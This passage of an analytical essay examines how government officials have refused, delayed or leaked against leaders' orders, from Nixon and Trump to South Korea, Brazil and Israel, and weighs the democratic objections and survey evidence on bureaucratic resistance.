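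Richardson and Ruckelshaus resigned one after the other and urged Bork, the next in line, to stay, whereas the officials in 2021 threatened to resign together. Trump could have replaced Rosen immediately, but he could not have rebuilt the department's leadership in the 17 days before his term ended. A letter from a department whose leaders had just resigned would also have persuaded few people in Georgia.

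Even with Clark in charge, the plan would have faced serious obstacles. The electoral college had voted on 14 December, judges had rejected dozens of lawsuits, and Georgia's Republican governor and secretary of state were standing by the result. The letter might still have given members of Congress a reason to object to the count on 6 January. The refusals at the Justice Department closed one route to overturning the election, but the other routes depended on other people. Trump continued to press his vice-president to reject electoral votes, and the refusals did not prevent the attack on the Capitol.

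### Martial law in South Korea

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. Lawmakers got past the police and soldiers around the National Assembly and, at about one in the morning, voted 190 to 0 to end it. Yoon lifted it roughly six hours after his announcement. Most civilian officials heard about martial law from television and had little time to obey or refuse orders.

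At least one senior Justice Ministry official refused openly. Ryu Hyuk, the ministry's inspector general, resigned that night rather than take part in a meeting about carrying out martial law. Hong Jang-won, a deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, testified that Yoon told him by telephone to help round people up, and that he did not act on a list of politicians to arrest. Yoon disputed his account of the call. Hong had spent much of his career in the service but held his post by appointment, and he lost it within days.

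Neither man decided the outcome. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police having carried out their duties passively. Civilian refusal cannot be separated from military refusal here, because soldiers who moved slowly gave lawmakers the time they needed. The police are a mixed case. They closed the Assembly's gates, but some lawmakers climbed the fence to get in.

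Among senior officials, the courts found much more compliance than refusal. Several ministers said they had objected when Yoon told them his plan shortly before the announcement, but none stopped it. In January 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, to 23 years in prison. It found that he had helped make the declaration look as though it had gone through a proper cabinet meeting. In February it sentenced the former interior minister, Lee Sang-min, to seven years over an order to cut off power and water to news organisations, which he had passed on to the fire service but which nobody carried out. These were first-instance judgments against political appointees, and they are weak evidence of how ministry staff would have behaved if martial law had lasted a week.

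### American refusals since 2025

Career officials were more prominent in the American cases that followed Trump's return to office. In January 2025 David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, resisted DOGE's request for access to the systems he oversaw, which pay out trillions of dollars a year. His refusal lasted only days before the administration put him on leave, and he announced his retirement on 31 January. The Treasury secretary approved the access at about the same time, and Tom Krause, one of the people who had sought it, soon took over Lebryk's duties. It took a lawsuit by a group of states and a federal judge's order on 8 February to interrupt the access again, and the courts later relaxed the order's limits.

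On 10 February 2025 the acting deputy attorney general, Emil Bove, told federal prosecutors in Manhattan to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Danielle Sassoon, a career prosecutor whom the administration had appointed to lead the office temporarily, refused. She wrote to the attorney general that Adams's lawyers had in effect offered his help with immigration enforcement in exchange for a dismissal. The lawyers denied this. Sassoon resigned on 13 February. The department moved the case to its public corruption unit in Washington, whose leaders also resigned. At least seven prosecutors left within two days. Bove then told the unit's remaining lawyers to find someone to sign the motion to dismiss. A veteran prosecutor agreed, reportedly to spare his colleagues, and the department filed the motion on 14 February.

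The motion would have left the department free to charge Adams again, giving it continuing leverage over him. In April the judge, Dale Ho, dismissed the case permanently to remove that threat. He could not make the government prosecute, so the order to drop the case achieved its main aim. The refusals had put the alleged bargain on the public record before he ruled, and they may have helped deny the administration that leverage.

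A refusal in Virginia had a less direct effect. Erik Siebert, a career prosecutor serving as interim US attorney there, left under pressure in September 2025 after resisting charges against critics of Trump. Within three days he was replaced, at Trump's behest, by Lindsey Halligan, a former personal lawyer of the president with no experience as a prosecutor. She obtained an indictment of James Comey, the former FBI director, on 25 September, shortly before the deadline for charging him, and later obtained another against Letitia James, New York's attorney general. Halligan presented both cases to the grand juries alone and was the only prosecutor to sign the indictments. In November a federal judge ruled that her appointment was unlawful and threw out both indictments. The government appealed. The indictments might have survived that challenge if a validly appointed prosecutor had joined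 her, so the career staff's reluctance apparently still mattered after Siebert left.

In January 2026, at least six federal prosecutors in Minnesota resigned amid a dispute over the government's handling of the killing of Renée Good. The FBI supervisor Tracee Mergen also left over the case. The prosecutors reportedly objected to pressure to investigate Good's widow. One of them, Joseph Thompson, had led large fraud prosecutions in the state, which the administration had made a priority. The administration lost experienced staff, but decisions about the Good case were left to people who had not resigned over it.

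### How much the refusals changed

The time it took to find a willing person varied enormously:

| Order | Main refusers | Time to find someone willing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for Kapp, 1920 | Career officials | Not found in Berlin within four days | Failed |
| Audit Nixon's opponents, 1970–73 | Appointees | Three commissioners, none fully willing | Audits from Dean's list blocked, but aides got other tax information |
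| Fire Cox, 1973 | Appointees | Hours | Carried out, but a new prosecutor resumed the work |
| Send the Georgia letter, 2021 | Appointees | Already available | Abandoned |
| Open the Treasury payment systems, 2025 | Career official | Days at most | Carried out, then restricted by a court |
| Drop the Adams case, 2025 | Career prosecutors | One day after Sassoon resigned | Carried out, but without the option of charging him again |
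| Charge Comey, 2025 | Career prosecutor in an appointee's post | Three days | Carried out, then thrown out by a judge |

Resignation was least effective when the leader needed only one signature. Any lawyer with the right authority could fire Cox or ask a judge to drop the charges against Adams, so the leader only had to keep asking until someone agreed. In such cases a resignation can even help the leader, because it saves him from having to dismiss someone and leaves one fewer person to refuse the next order. Richardson tried to limit the damage to his department by keeping Bork in place, but this also helped Nixon by giving him the signature he wanted.

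Refusal achieved more when the task needed many people, or when the leader had little time. Kapp needed the staff of whole ministries. In January 2021, Trump had time to appoint Clark but not to replace everyone who would have left with Rosen.

Most of these attempts also met other opposition, so it is hard to isolate what officials contributed. Kapp faced a general strike, and Trump faced judges and state officials who would not change the election result. In Seoul the Assembly voted before most of the bureaucracy had anything to do. Dean's list is the best evidence for refusal as an independent cause. When Walters locked it away in September 1972, no court had ruled on it and the public did not know it existed. The White House had to find other ways into the tax files, and Walters's refusal is the simplest explanation for why the audits on the list did not take place.

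Job protection is also a limited explanation for that case and several others. Walters, Shultz, Richardson and Rosen had no tenure. Most of them could expect a good career elsewhere, and Walters was already keen to return to private practice, so their loss from dismissal (L in the earlier model) was fairly small. Lebryk and Sassoon had spent years in protected employment, but tenure did not keep either of them in a position to block the order. Job protection may matter more for a middle-ranking official with a mortgage, but these episodes reveal much less about such officials.

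Famous cases are also a poor sample. Officials who refused left memoirs, letters and testimony for historians to study, while those who obeyed had good reason to keep quiet. Koncewicz set out to write about people who said no to Nixon, and Sharp and Jenkins examine three defeated coups while acknowledging that similar resistance has failed elsewhere. A refusal that nobody noticed also leaves little trace, whether the leader dropped the order or quickly found someone else to carry it out. Nearly forty years after his dismissal, Ruckelshaus said in an interview that Koncewicz quotes that others in government had said no without anyone realising it. Without a count of unlawful orders, including those that officials quietly carried out, these cases cannot show how often open refusal works.

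## Delay, procedure and disclosure

A leader can replace officials who refuse openly, and in the American cases since 2025 that usually took a few days at most. Replacing an official is much harder if the leader does not know that the official is resisting. Quiet noncompliance can therefore delay an order longer than a resignation can, and the official suffers less for it as long as nobody notices. It also leaves little evidence. Most accounts of it come from officials and the appointees who supervised them, and both groups have reasons to slant their accounts.

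### Ways to slow an order down

*Bureaucratic Resistance from Below*, written by the law professor Jennifer Nou soon after the 2016 election, lists tactics that American officials had used against their superiors, beginning with slow-walking, or deliberately delaying work. When the Reagan administration tried to cut food stamps and count ketchup as a vegetable in school lunches, one Agriculture Department staff member did what was technically required but would not argue for the policies. An appointee who has never written a regulation cannot easily tell whether a draft needs three weeks or a year, and would still have to prove that any delay was deliberate.

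An official can also ask for the order in writing, or ask the agency's lawyers whether it is legal. Both requests are proper, so a superior has trouble punishing an official for making them. A superior who doubts that the order is legal may drop it rather than sign it, and a legal review takes time. Neither request helps much if the superior is willing to sign and the lawyers approve the order.

Some officials delay an order by following every rule that applies to it. *Uncivil Obedience*, a law review article on protest through strict compliance, opens with California motorists who campaigned against the 55 mph speed limit in 1993 by driving no faster than 55. They broke no law but infuriated the drivers around them. A ministry can similarly delay an order by holding every consultation in the manual, including those that staff normally skip.

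Officials can also resist by doing more work than their superiors want. Under George W. Bush, career staff at the Environmental Protection Agency compiled more than 600 pages on how existing law might allow the agency to regulate greenhouse gases. The agency's head added a preface explaining his scepticism, but Nou writes that the record helped later regulators. In *Bureaucratic Power*, Nou reviews a book by Rachel Potter on how both civil servants and appointees use their knowledge of rule-making to protect policies from presidents, Congress and the courts.

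Withholding expertise takes the least effort. Without lying, an official can answer only the exact question asked and not mention that a different form would solve the problem. New appointees are the most vulnerable because they don't yet know what to ask.

### Leaks and protected disclosures

Officials who cannot stop an order themselves may disclose it to someone who can. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a US air marshal, told a reporter that his agency planned to take marshals off long-distance flights during a hijacking alert. Members of Congress protested, and the agency dropped the plan within days. It fired MacLean in 2006 after learning that he was the source. The Supreme Court did not rule until 2015 that whistleblower law could protect him.

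American law protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, gross waste, an abuse of authority or a specific danger to the public, but it does not protect public disclosures that a statute forbids or that contain classified information. Employees who hold such information can take it to certain congressional committees or to an inspector general, an internal investigator who can demand an agency's documents. Nou counts more than 70 federal agencies with inspectors general. But the president can dismiss many of these inspectors, and Trump removed about 17 in one night in January 2025. According to OPM (2026), the employing agency, rather than the independent Office of Special Counsel, will enforce the ban on reprisals for career jobs that the government reclassifies under its 2026 rule.

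Officials who leak to the press take more risk than those who report through official channels, but they need less proof. They choose what to release, and the agency may be unable to correct a misleading account without disclosing more information. Adam White's working paper on resistance at the EPA quotes a union president who recalled staff leaking to the press in the Reagan years and said social media now made leaking quicker.

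*Bureaucracy Reconsidered*, an essay in The Ideas Letter by the Brazilian scholar Gabriela Lotta, describes a formal complaint that had a large effect. In 2021 a career official in Brazil's health ministry reported that President Jair Bolsonaro's appointees were pressing him to approve an overpriced purchase of Covid vaccines. A Senate inquiry into the government's handling of the pandemic was already under way, and it heard his evidence in public. The ministry suspended the contract within days. Without the inquiry, the official would probably have had only the ministry's own channels, which the appointees controlled.

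### What the extra time is worth

Delay only postpones an order, so its value depends on what other people do in the meantime. Suppose, hypothetically, that a court or legislature has a 10 percent chance of stopping an unlawful order in any given month. The chance that it acts before the order is carried out is then 10 percent with a one-month delay and 47 percent with a six-month delay (1 − 0.9^6). If the leader's party controls those bodies and the monthly chance is only 1 percent, a six-month delay gives a 6 percent chance. If the monthly chance is zero, delay helps only if an election intervenes. An official who stalls for six months uses up a sixth of the remaining term of a leader with three years left, and keeps a leader with five months left from carrying out the order at all.

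Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Resisting democratic backsliding* reports that civil society groups in Malawi, Zambia and Benin brought lawsuits that gave judges the chance to make pro-democratic rulings. Resistance became much less effective where the ruling party had a parliamentary supermajority, partly because courts and bureaucracies lost their independence.

In 2019 the Trump administration froze about $390 million in military aid that Congress had approved for Ukraine. Mark Sandy, a career official at the White House budget office, questioned whether this was legal, and a political appointee soon took over signing the papers that kept the freeze in place. In August an intelligence officer complained to an inspector general about a call in which Trump had asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general told a House committee on 9 September that a complaint existed,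 and the White House released the aid two days later. Congress's auditors later concluded that the freeze had broken the law. The House impeached Trump, the Senate acquitted him, and he dismissed the inspector general in April 2020.

Sandy's objection alone did not stop the freeze, because imposing it required only a signature. Delay is far more effective against work with many steps, such as writing a regulation, publishing it for comment and defending it in court. Elected governments also do much of their ordinary lawful work through such steps, so delay can obstruct that work too.

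### What officials told interviewers

Rosemary O'Leary, a scholar of public administration, calls quiet resistance "guerrilla government", which she defines in *The New Guerrilla Government* (2017) as public servants working against their superiors' wishes, whether stated or not. She writes in *Guerrilla Employees* (2010) that the guerrillas typically choose for strategic reasons not to go public. Her definition doesn't depend on whether the superior's wishes are lawful, so it covers both an official who stalls an illegal order and one who protects a favourite programme from budget cuts.

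O'Leary expects more of this when superiors suppress dissent. In the University of Kansas' *How public organizations can manage dissent to avoid possible leaks, 'guerrilla government'* (2017), she predicted that Trump's restrictions on professional staff would produce more leaks. The Business of Government (2010) summarises her advice to managers, which includes encouraging candid debate, opening several channels for dissent and setting limits on it. She also warns that guerrillas can act in ways managers will never discover, which makes these acts hard to study as well.

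The most detailed evidence from the first Trump administration comes from *Walking the Moral Tightrope* (Kucinskas and Zylan, 2023), which draws on 127 interviews with middle- and high-ranking officials. The interviews took place in March–August 2017, June–November 2018 and December 2019–March 2020. The officials came from nearly every executive agency, with the largest groups from the EPA and the departments of health, justice and state, because the researchers wanted more people from the most contested agencies.

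Few officials were willing to talk. In the podcast interview *How Bureaucrats Deal with Political Chaos Above*, Kucinskas told Grossmann that her teams collected 391 surveys at two protest marches in 2017. Only 12 respondents said they were federal employees willing to be interviewed, and the teams interviewed seven of them. The researchers found the rest mostly through professional networks and introductions. They interviewed 77 people in total, none of them Republicans. Eleven were former employees who described conflicts under earlier presidents.

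Most of the officials disliked the administration but largely complied. They worried about being complicit in its conduct, but seemed to worry more about violating professional norms. Some reworded their projects to avoid the phrase "climate change", although others said they reworded projects whenever the government changed. Some kept records of conduct they thought improper. Few reported deliberately delaying work, and Kucinskas attributes their restraint to a professional culture of serving the government. She says about five resisted openly. One was a lawyer who told appointees that a colleague's plan was illegal and refused to sign a document that somebody had edited to reverse her meaning. The lawyer felt able to do this because a Republican appointee several levels above her was protecting her.

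Kucinskas and Zylan found that officials were more likely to express dissent or cause delays when colleagues or supervisors supported them, but supervisors rarely did. Officials came to see formal complaint channels as risky because appointees treated using them as disloyalty. By the end of the study, a fifth of the original interviewees had left the government. Kucinskas's *Accounting for Institutional Limitations on Agency Under Trump* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes officials trying to be loyal to the Constitution, the law, their agency, their profession and the president all at once, with no agreed way to rank these loyalties when they conflicted.

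Kucinskas argues that her sample should have exaggerated resistance, since she recruited at protests and interviewed no Republicans. But this does not account for what participants were unwilling to admit. An official who had deliberately stalled a lawful regulation would have had good reason to keep quiet about it or not to take part. The interviews also ended in March 2020, before the last months of the term, when delay could do the most damage.

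In Brazil, Bolsonaro's government made resistance more dangerous from the start. Lotta writes that he dismissed some 3,500 civil servants within three days of taking office. She cites a qualitative study by Story, Lotta and Tavares in which abusive supervision went together with disengagement and silence among staff at agencies run by appointed outsiders. Another qualitative study she cites describes officials and appointees fighting over legal and management procedures. Silence is hard to interpret in such a setting, because an official who has given up and one who is quietly obstructing may both do very little work. Sharon Gilad, commenting in the Stanford Social Innovation Review on an experiment with Brazilian officials, was more hopeful that a strong civil service can slow democratic erosion.

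### The appointees' account

The fullest catalogue of quiet resistance comes from people who want to end it. America First Policy Institute's *Tales From the Swamp*, first published in 2022, is by James Sherk, who worked in Trump's White House from 2017 to 2021 and led the policy process that produced Schedule F. He interviewed former appointees about career staff who withheld information, delayed work, produced unusable drafts and leaked. Nearly all his examples concern ordinary policy, not attempts to weaken courts or elections. In several of them, however, the staff said that the law was on their side:

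| Order | What staff did, according to appointees | Was the order lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze hiring, 2017 | Health department staff backdated start dates to the day before Trump took office | Apparently yes |
| Republish the school-lunch rule, 2020 | Took months over a notice that needed days | Yes; a judge had found that the department had the authority |
| Roll back a special-education rule | Would not draft the change | Staff said the statute allowed only the existing rule |
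| Justify guidance letting states reverse pandemic voting changes | Wrote a memo arguing against it | The staff lawyer said it had no legal basis |
| Draft labour board decisions overturning precedents | Refused | Staff said appointees were ignoring the law, though the board may overrule itself |
| Sue Yale over its admissions | Refused to join the case | Unsettled at the time |

The school-lunch case is the most damaging to the officials because, if Sherk's account is right, a few employees defeated a lawful policy by delaying it. A judge had struck down the department's 2018 rule in April 2020 because of a mistake in the public comment process, which the department could fix by starting the process again. Sherk reports that staff pretended not to know how to prepare the notice. It appeared only in November, too late for the administration to finish the rule.

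Some of the legal disputes are less clear than Sherk suggests. He says that a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *Brnovich*, contradicted the memo on voting, but the lawyer wrote the memo before that decision. When the department sued Yale in 2020, precedent still allowed universities to give race some weight in admissions, which the Supreme Court ended in 2023. In other cases the staff's legal claims look weak. Food and Drug Administration officials insisted in February 2020 that laboratories needed their authorisation for Covid tests. Appointees concluded that the agency had no such power over tests that laboratories developed themselves, and a federal judge in Texas took the same view in 2025.

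Sherk's sources are anonymous, and his phrase "political appointees" can mean a single person. The accused staff's side appears only where he reports their arguments secondhand. But a few cases rest on documents. A freedom-of-information request turned up emails in which regional directors of the labour board celebrated their "resistance". The chief architect of the agency that oversees federal buildings emailed a draft executive order on architecture to outsiders with the subject line "For your eyes only … for now."

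Sherk also concedes that faithful public servants were a majority or near-majority in most agencies. At the Labor Department, hostile lawyers attacked every controversial draft. Appointees called this "red teaming" and thought it improved the final rules, although they sometimes struggled to tell a real legal problem from a policy complaint.

Sherk's most ambitious claim is that government lawyers deliberately defended rules badly. Agencies normally win about two thirds of procedural challenges to new rules, but the first Trump administration lost most of them. Sherk acknowledges that opponents chose friendly courts. Appointees who distrusted their staff may also have written many rules themselves and made procedural mistakes through inexperience, so the rate of defeats alone does not establish sabotage.

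Sherk's account and the interviews with officials could both be accurate, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose that 5 percent of officials quietly obstruct policies they dislike. A researcher who interviews 66 officials would expect to meet about three of them. An appointee whose regulation needs work from 20 officials has a 64 percent chance of encountering at least one (1 − 0.95^20). The researcher could therefore truthfully report that obstruction was rare, even though most appointees in that position would encounter it and could truthfully call it common.

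### The democratic objection

Hidden delay gives unelected employees a veto over policy that they do not have to defend in public. People who voted for looser school-lunch rules in 2016 had a right to expect their government to try to deliver them. These voters could punish the president if he failed, but not the employees who delayed the notice, and most will never learn that the notice existed. Elected leaders can seldom remove such employees. By Sherk's calculation, agencies dismissed about 0.25 percent of tenured federal employees for misconduct or poor performance in 2020.

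Secrecy also makes elections less informative because voters cannot tell a bad policy from a sabotaged one, as in Heo and Wirsching's model. Conservative governments will probably meet more obstruction, since a study that Sherk cites found about twice as many Democrats as Republicans among federal employees in 2019. But officials on the right have resisted too. Nou mentions immigration officers who challenged the Obama administration's instructions on undocumented immigrants in court, although they at least did so openly.

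This objection has a long tradition. Max Weber, the German sociologist whose account of bureaucracy still dominates the field, held that an official may warn a superior that an order is wrong. If the superior insists, the official's honour lies in carrying it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. Weber had watched a powerful Prussian bureaucracy overshadow weak politicians, and *Resisting illiberalism* (Bauer, 2026) notes that he feared domination by officials more than disloyalty. In the 1940s the political scientist Herman Finer likewise defended a strict chain of command against Carl Friedrich, who trusted in officials' professional norms.

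Secret delay is a problem even when an official believes an order is unlawful, because an official who dislikes a policy has a motive to find it illegal and, by delaying in secret, never has to test that opinion before a judge. Resistance also gives leaders an argument for weakening job protection. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* (2026) reports that the Trump administration's 2026 rule on reclassifying career jobs relies on the president's finding that "policy resistance is a significant problem".

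### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the president is not the only elected authority. Democracy Forward's *OPM Civil Service Protections Comment* (2023) argues that civil servants have duties to the Constitution, Congress and the law as well as to the president's agenda. This argument supports an official who resists an order to withhold money that Congress has told the government to spend, because the official is protecting a decision made by elected legislators. It does not justify the delay to the school-lunch notice, because no law required the old standards to stay.

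Others think critics misjudge officials' motives. Katzen (2020), who under President Clinton ran the White House office that reviews regulations, recalls misreading the departure of a staff member who in fact supported her approach and was leaving for a better job. She found the career staff diligent and conscientious. Her experience is a useful warning against treating every slow or sceptical official as an enemy, but it doesn't help with those who do obstruct.

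Michael Bauer, a professor of public administration, offers a more direct justification. In *Administrative responses to democratic backsliding* (2023), he considers officials whose obedience might make them accomplices in dismantling a democracy. He restates the threshold in a later article, saying that resistance becomes legitimate when a government expands its executive power and undermines constitutional constraints, rights or institutional checks. Officials owe ordinary loyalty to a government that stays within its democratic role.

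Bauer looks for a philosophical basis in Hegel, who regarded officials as a "universal class" that serves the general interest and applies the law with judgment. He admits that Hegel had no theory of resistance and took the legitimacy of the state for granted. The threshold is hard to apply in practice, because it concerns the government as a whole and an official has to decide whether to follow a particular order. Even a government that is attacking the courts will issue many harmless instructions, such as those about school lunches. Officials who decide for themselves that the threshold has been crossed may be wrong, or may simply dislike the election winner.

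Nou's answer is narrower. Her 2019 article *Civil Servant Disobedience*, which Michael Herz reviews in Jotwell, borrows from the philosophy of civil disobedience. It considers only career staff who defy their superiors publicly and from sincere conviction, and it sets these conditions:

- Appointees have stopped listening to what staff tell them.
- The official has tried every internal remedy that is not futile.
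- The official acts within their own expertise and keeps to the norms of their profession.
- The official accepts the legal consequences.
- The order clearly violates a relevant value, usually legality.

Nou allows that a lawful but morally repugnant order might justify disobedience. Herz thinks she should also ask how serious the violation is, since a clear breach of a trivial rule would hardly justify defiance. To the objection that officials can always resign, Nou replies that resignation also harms the government and the official. She accepts that disobedience will provoke a backlash from the president. Her conditions rule out slow-walking, because officials cannot accept the consequences of disobedience they are hiding.

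### A rule of open objection

A rule that officials may resist only clearly unlawful orders, and only openly, would answer most of the democratic objection. Superiors would know who was refusing and why, and could overrule the official, assign the task to someone else or ask a court. The public could hear both sides. Under this rule, none of the secret delays in Sherk's report would be legitimate, whatever the staff thought of the policy.

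In an invented example, officials judge correctly nine times in ten whether an order is lawful. If they treat only clear cases as unlawful, they identify just 30 percent of unlawful orders but misjudge 0.5 percent of lawful ones.

| Unlawful orders in every 1,000 | Officials resist | Unlawful orders resisted | Lawful orders resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Whatever they judge unlawful | 9 | 99 |
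| 10 | Only clear cases | 3 | 5 |
| 200 | Whatever they judge unlawful | 180 | 80 |
| 200 | Only clear cases | 60 | 4 |

Under a mostly law-abiding government, officials who act on their own judgment resist eleven lawful orders for every unlawful one, even though their judgment is usually right. The narrow rule works much better in this case. Under a government that constantly breaks the law, the narrow rule lets through 120 unlawful orders that officials using their own judgment would have resisted. Many of these would be the small, arguable steps by which executives usually expand their power. Officials who invoke Bauer's threshold are claiming that their government has moved from the first situation to the second. If they do so too early, they will obstruct a lot of lawful policy.

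Officials who object openly show the leader whom to replace, and Cox was fired within hours of Nixon's first request. They also expose themselves to revenge. Reuters documented at least 470 targets of retribution in Trump's second term, including federal employees and prosecutors, according to the Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of Reuters*. If officials expect that treatment, few may object under a rule that permits only open objection.

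Officials can still gain some delay without hiding anything. An employee who tells a superior in writing that an order looks illegal, and asks for a legal opinion within a week, openly delays the order by a week. Hemmer (2014), in *Civil Servant Suits*, examines a slower route, in which employees ask a court to declare a command unlawful before they carry it out. The court then makes the final judgment instead of the employee. Such suits could also let judges review almost any order that depends on civil servants, a danger that Hemmer considers overstated.

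Open objection and secret delay both depend on someone outside the chain of command who will rule against the leader. Without such a person, objecting openly mostly shows the leader whom to dismiss next, and officials will be most tempted to delay in secret. But secret delay can then only hold up the leader's plans until the next election.

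## Which officials resist, according to surveys and experiments

Officials who secretly obstruct an order leave few traces, and those who refuse openly may differ from most of their colleagues. Researchers have therefore begun to ask large numbers of officials what they would do, which lets them compare those who say they would obey with those who say they would resist. But the answers reveal intentions rather than behavior, and mostly concern hypothetical orders.

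### How many say they would resist

Much of the evidence comes from Brazil, where the federal government has helped researchers to reach its staff. *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2017 survey of officials in 14 ministries and agencies. At the time, Michel Temer was facing allegations of bribery, and he had become president after Congress impeached his elected predecessor. The researchers invited 26,616 officials, and about 1,700 answered all the relevant questions. Respondents had to imagine that management insisted on a policy they were convinced was against the public interest and could cause society significant harm.

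| Response to the policy | Share who would do this often or always |
|---|---|
| Try to convince management to stop it | 64.3% |
| Privately try to convince colleagues not to implement it | 38.3% |
| Quit their position | 33.7% |
| Privately inform outside groups or the media | 30.4% |
| Privately disobey | 25.1% |
| Privately undermine it inside the agency | 24.4% |

About 12 percent would often use all four secret methods, while 7.5 percent would rarely or never resist in any way. Few of those willing to use a secret method saw it as a substitute for speaking up, since nearly three quarters of them would also object to management.

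The wording probably inflates these figures, because respondents start out certain that the policy is harmful. In a real ministry they would have to work that out, often without the facts. The question is also about harm to the public, not illegality. An official who thought Temer's proposed pension reform would ruin the poor could honestly promise to sabotage it, although proposing it was lawful. Schuster and colleagues recognise that officials and politicians can legitimately disagree about the public interest, and they chose Temer's government because they considered it a clear case of misrule, but that choice does not show which policies the respondents had in mind.

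João Guedes-Neto and Guy Peters asked about policies closer to executive aggrandizement. In their Brazilian experiments for *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage in Times of Democratic Backsliding* (2021), officials were willing to shirk and to sabotage when they thought a policy restricted freedom of the press or of expression. Their *Bureaucratic Resistance in Times of Democratic Backsliding* (2025) extended the research to 942 officials in three countries. Brazilians were the most willing to resist, followed by the British and then the Americans. Job protection might explain this order, but so might Brazil's more recent experience of dictatorship, and three countries are too few to tell.

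### How a list experiment hides an answer

An official may not want to admit to a stranger that she would sabotage her minister's policy. A list experiment lets her count sabotage among the actions she would take without revealing that she counted it.

Suppose researchers randomly divide 1,000 officials into two groups and ask how they would respond to an order to withhold public records from journalists. The first group sees four harmless responses, such as asking a colleague for advice or rereading the regulations. The second group sees the same four plus "carry out the order as slowly as I can". Officials report only how many of the responses they would choose, not which ones. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, the extra item accounts for the difference, so about 30 percent of officials would delay the order. Researchers cannot tell whether an official who answers "three"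 counted the delay. Only an answer of "five" reveals that an official would delay, so researchers try to pick harmless items that hardly anyone would choose together.

List experiments are valid only if respondents count honestly and the sensitive item does not change how they treat the others. They are also much less precise than direct questions. Lobo, Marinho and colleagues (2025) ran two list experiments with 557 Brazilian treasury attorneys under a far-right president. If half of the attorneys saw each version of a list and their counts had a standard deviation of 1, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for a direct question to all 557.

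The attorneys were widely willing to shirk when faced with antidemocratic directives, and somewhat less willing to sabotage. Their answers are useful evidence because they had little to gain by boasting and little to fear from telling the truth. Lobo and colleagues also found more resistance, especially sabotage, among attorneys who were not political appointees and who saw their role as autonomous. That finding is less certain because, on the same assumptions, a comparison between two equal halves of the sample has a margin of error of about 33 points, so only a very large difference would be distinguishable from chance.

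### Whether officials see a threat

Officials in experiments like these are told which policy is bad, but in practice they have to recognise it themselves, and they may disagree. In January 2023 Israel's new government announced a plan, which its opponents call the legal overhaul, to limit the Supreme Court's powers, let parliament re-enact laws the court had struck down, and replace the career legal advisers in ministries with political appointees. Many Israelis protested against the plan, but others demonstrated in its favour.

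*Career Civil Servants' Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding* (Alon-Barkat, Gilad and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 394 middle-ranking and senior career officials from 27 Israeli ministries, conducted in February and March 2023. Most saw the government's planned judicial overhaul as a threat to democracy, but their views covered the whole range. Secular officials and women were more worried than religious officials and men, as among Israeli citizens generally. Religiosity and gender together accounted for 46.5 percent of the variation. One official who wanted reform described colleagues obstructing a minister through tricks and leaks, a complaint similar to those American appointees have made about their own staff.

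The link with social groups partly results from how the researchers measured perceptions. They thought it improper to ask government employees directly about the plan, so five of their six questions asked what the official's family and close friends thought of it. An official from a religious family who privately feared for the courts would have scored as unworried. Officials' written comments confirm that they disagreed with one another about the plan, but the survey cannot show how many disagreed with their own family and friends.

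Officials who saw a greater threat were more likely to want to leave government. Among those with above-median scores for perceived threat, 36 percent said they would probably accept a job outside government at similar pay, compared with 20 percent of the rest. Only 17 percent expected to speak up more about their unit's work over the next five years, compared with 28 percent of the rest, and the same percentages expected to work harder. Officials wanted to leave partly because they expected promotion to depend on loyalty. In interviews, they also worried about losing influence over policy, which would fit the *Slackers and Zealots* model, but this fear did not separately predict a wish to leave in the statistical analysis.

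These results seem to conflict with the Brazilian survey, in which most officials said they would object to a harmful policy, but the questions were different. The Brazilians imagined arguing against one policy, while the Israelis predicted how much they would speak up in general under ministers they expected to ignore them. An official could protest against a particular order and still gradually stop offering advice. The silent Brazilian staff in Story, Lotta and Tavares's *(Mis)led by an Outsider* may have stopped offering advice in the same way.

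The researchers could not recruit Israeli officials through the government, so they used university policy schools, professional networks and social media. Highly educated officials were over-represented, so the sample probably includes too many opponents of the plan. Only four Palestinian citizens of Israel took part.

### Motivation and job security

Officials who agree that a policy is harmful still differ in what they would do about it. Schuster and colleagues measured public service motivation, a desire to serve the public even at some personal cost. Each extra point of motivation was associated with an increase of 0.7 in objecting to management, 0.5 in quitting and 0.2 in sabotage, on a frequency scale from 0 to 4. Officials most willing to sacrifice their own interests were particularly inclined to quit, while sabotage appealed particularly to those who found public service meaningful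 in itself.

Officials who thought they could easily be dismissed and those whose superiors supervised them closely were less willing to sabotage. Neither group was significantly less willing to object or to quit. If that pattern is causal, weakening job protection would mainly reduce secret obstruction, the form of resistance that is hardest to defend in a democracy, and would have little effect on open objection.

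The survey is a weak basis for predicting how officials would behave if the government abolished tenure. Nearly all of these officials had strong tenure and differed mainly in how secure they felt. Someone with a permanent contract may feel free to argue with a manager even if she thinks the government could eventually remove her. Without tenure, she might see even arguing as dangerous. The survey also compares people at one moment and does not follow anyone whose protection changed.

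Schuster and colleagues cite a contrasting experiment by Hollibaugh, Miles and Newswander, in which neither the likelihood nor the type of retaliation significantly affected US federal employees' stated willingness to rebel. Schuster and colleagues suggest that losing a government job is worse in Brazil because there are fewer good private jobs. In the earlier model, L is larger there, so a given change in d matters more. However, only 3.7 percent of the Americans the researchers contacted took part, and those who did may be unusually unafraid of retaliation.

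### Colleagues, unions and managers

An official's willingness to resist also depends on what she expects from the people around her, as the coordination problem would predict. But the effect of supportive colleagues is hard to isolate in an ordinary survey, because an agency that has them may also have a strong union and a good complaints office.

A conjoint experiment separates the effects of an agency's features by describing imaginary agencies to officials and choosing each feature at random. Supportive and unsupportive colleagues are then equally likely to appear with a strong professional association, or with any other feature. If officials say they would object in 60 percent of cases with supportive colleagues and 50 percent of cases without them, the colleagues account for the ten-point difference, because the other features average out.

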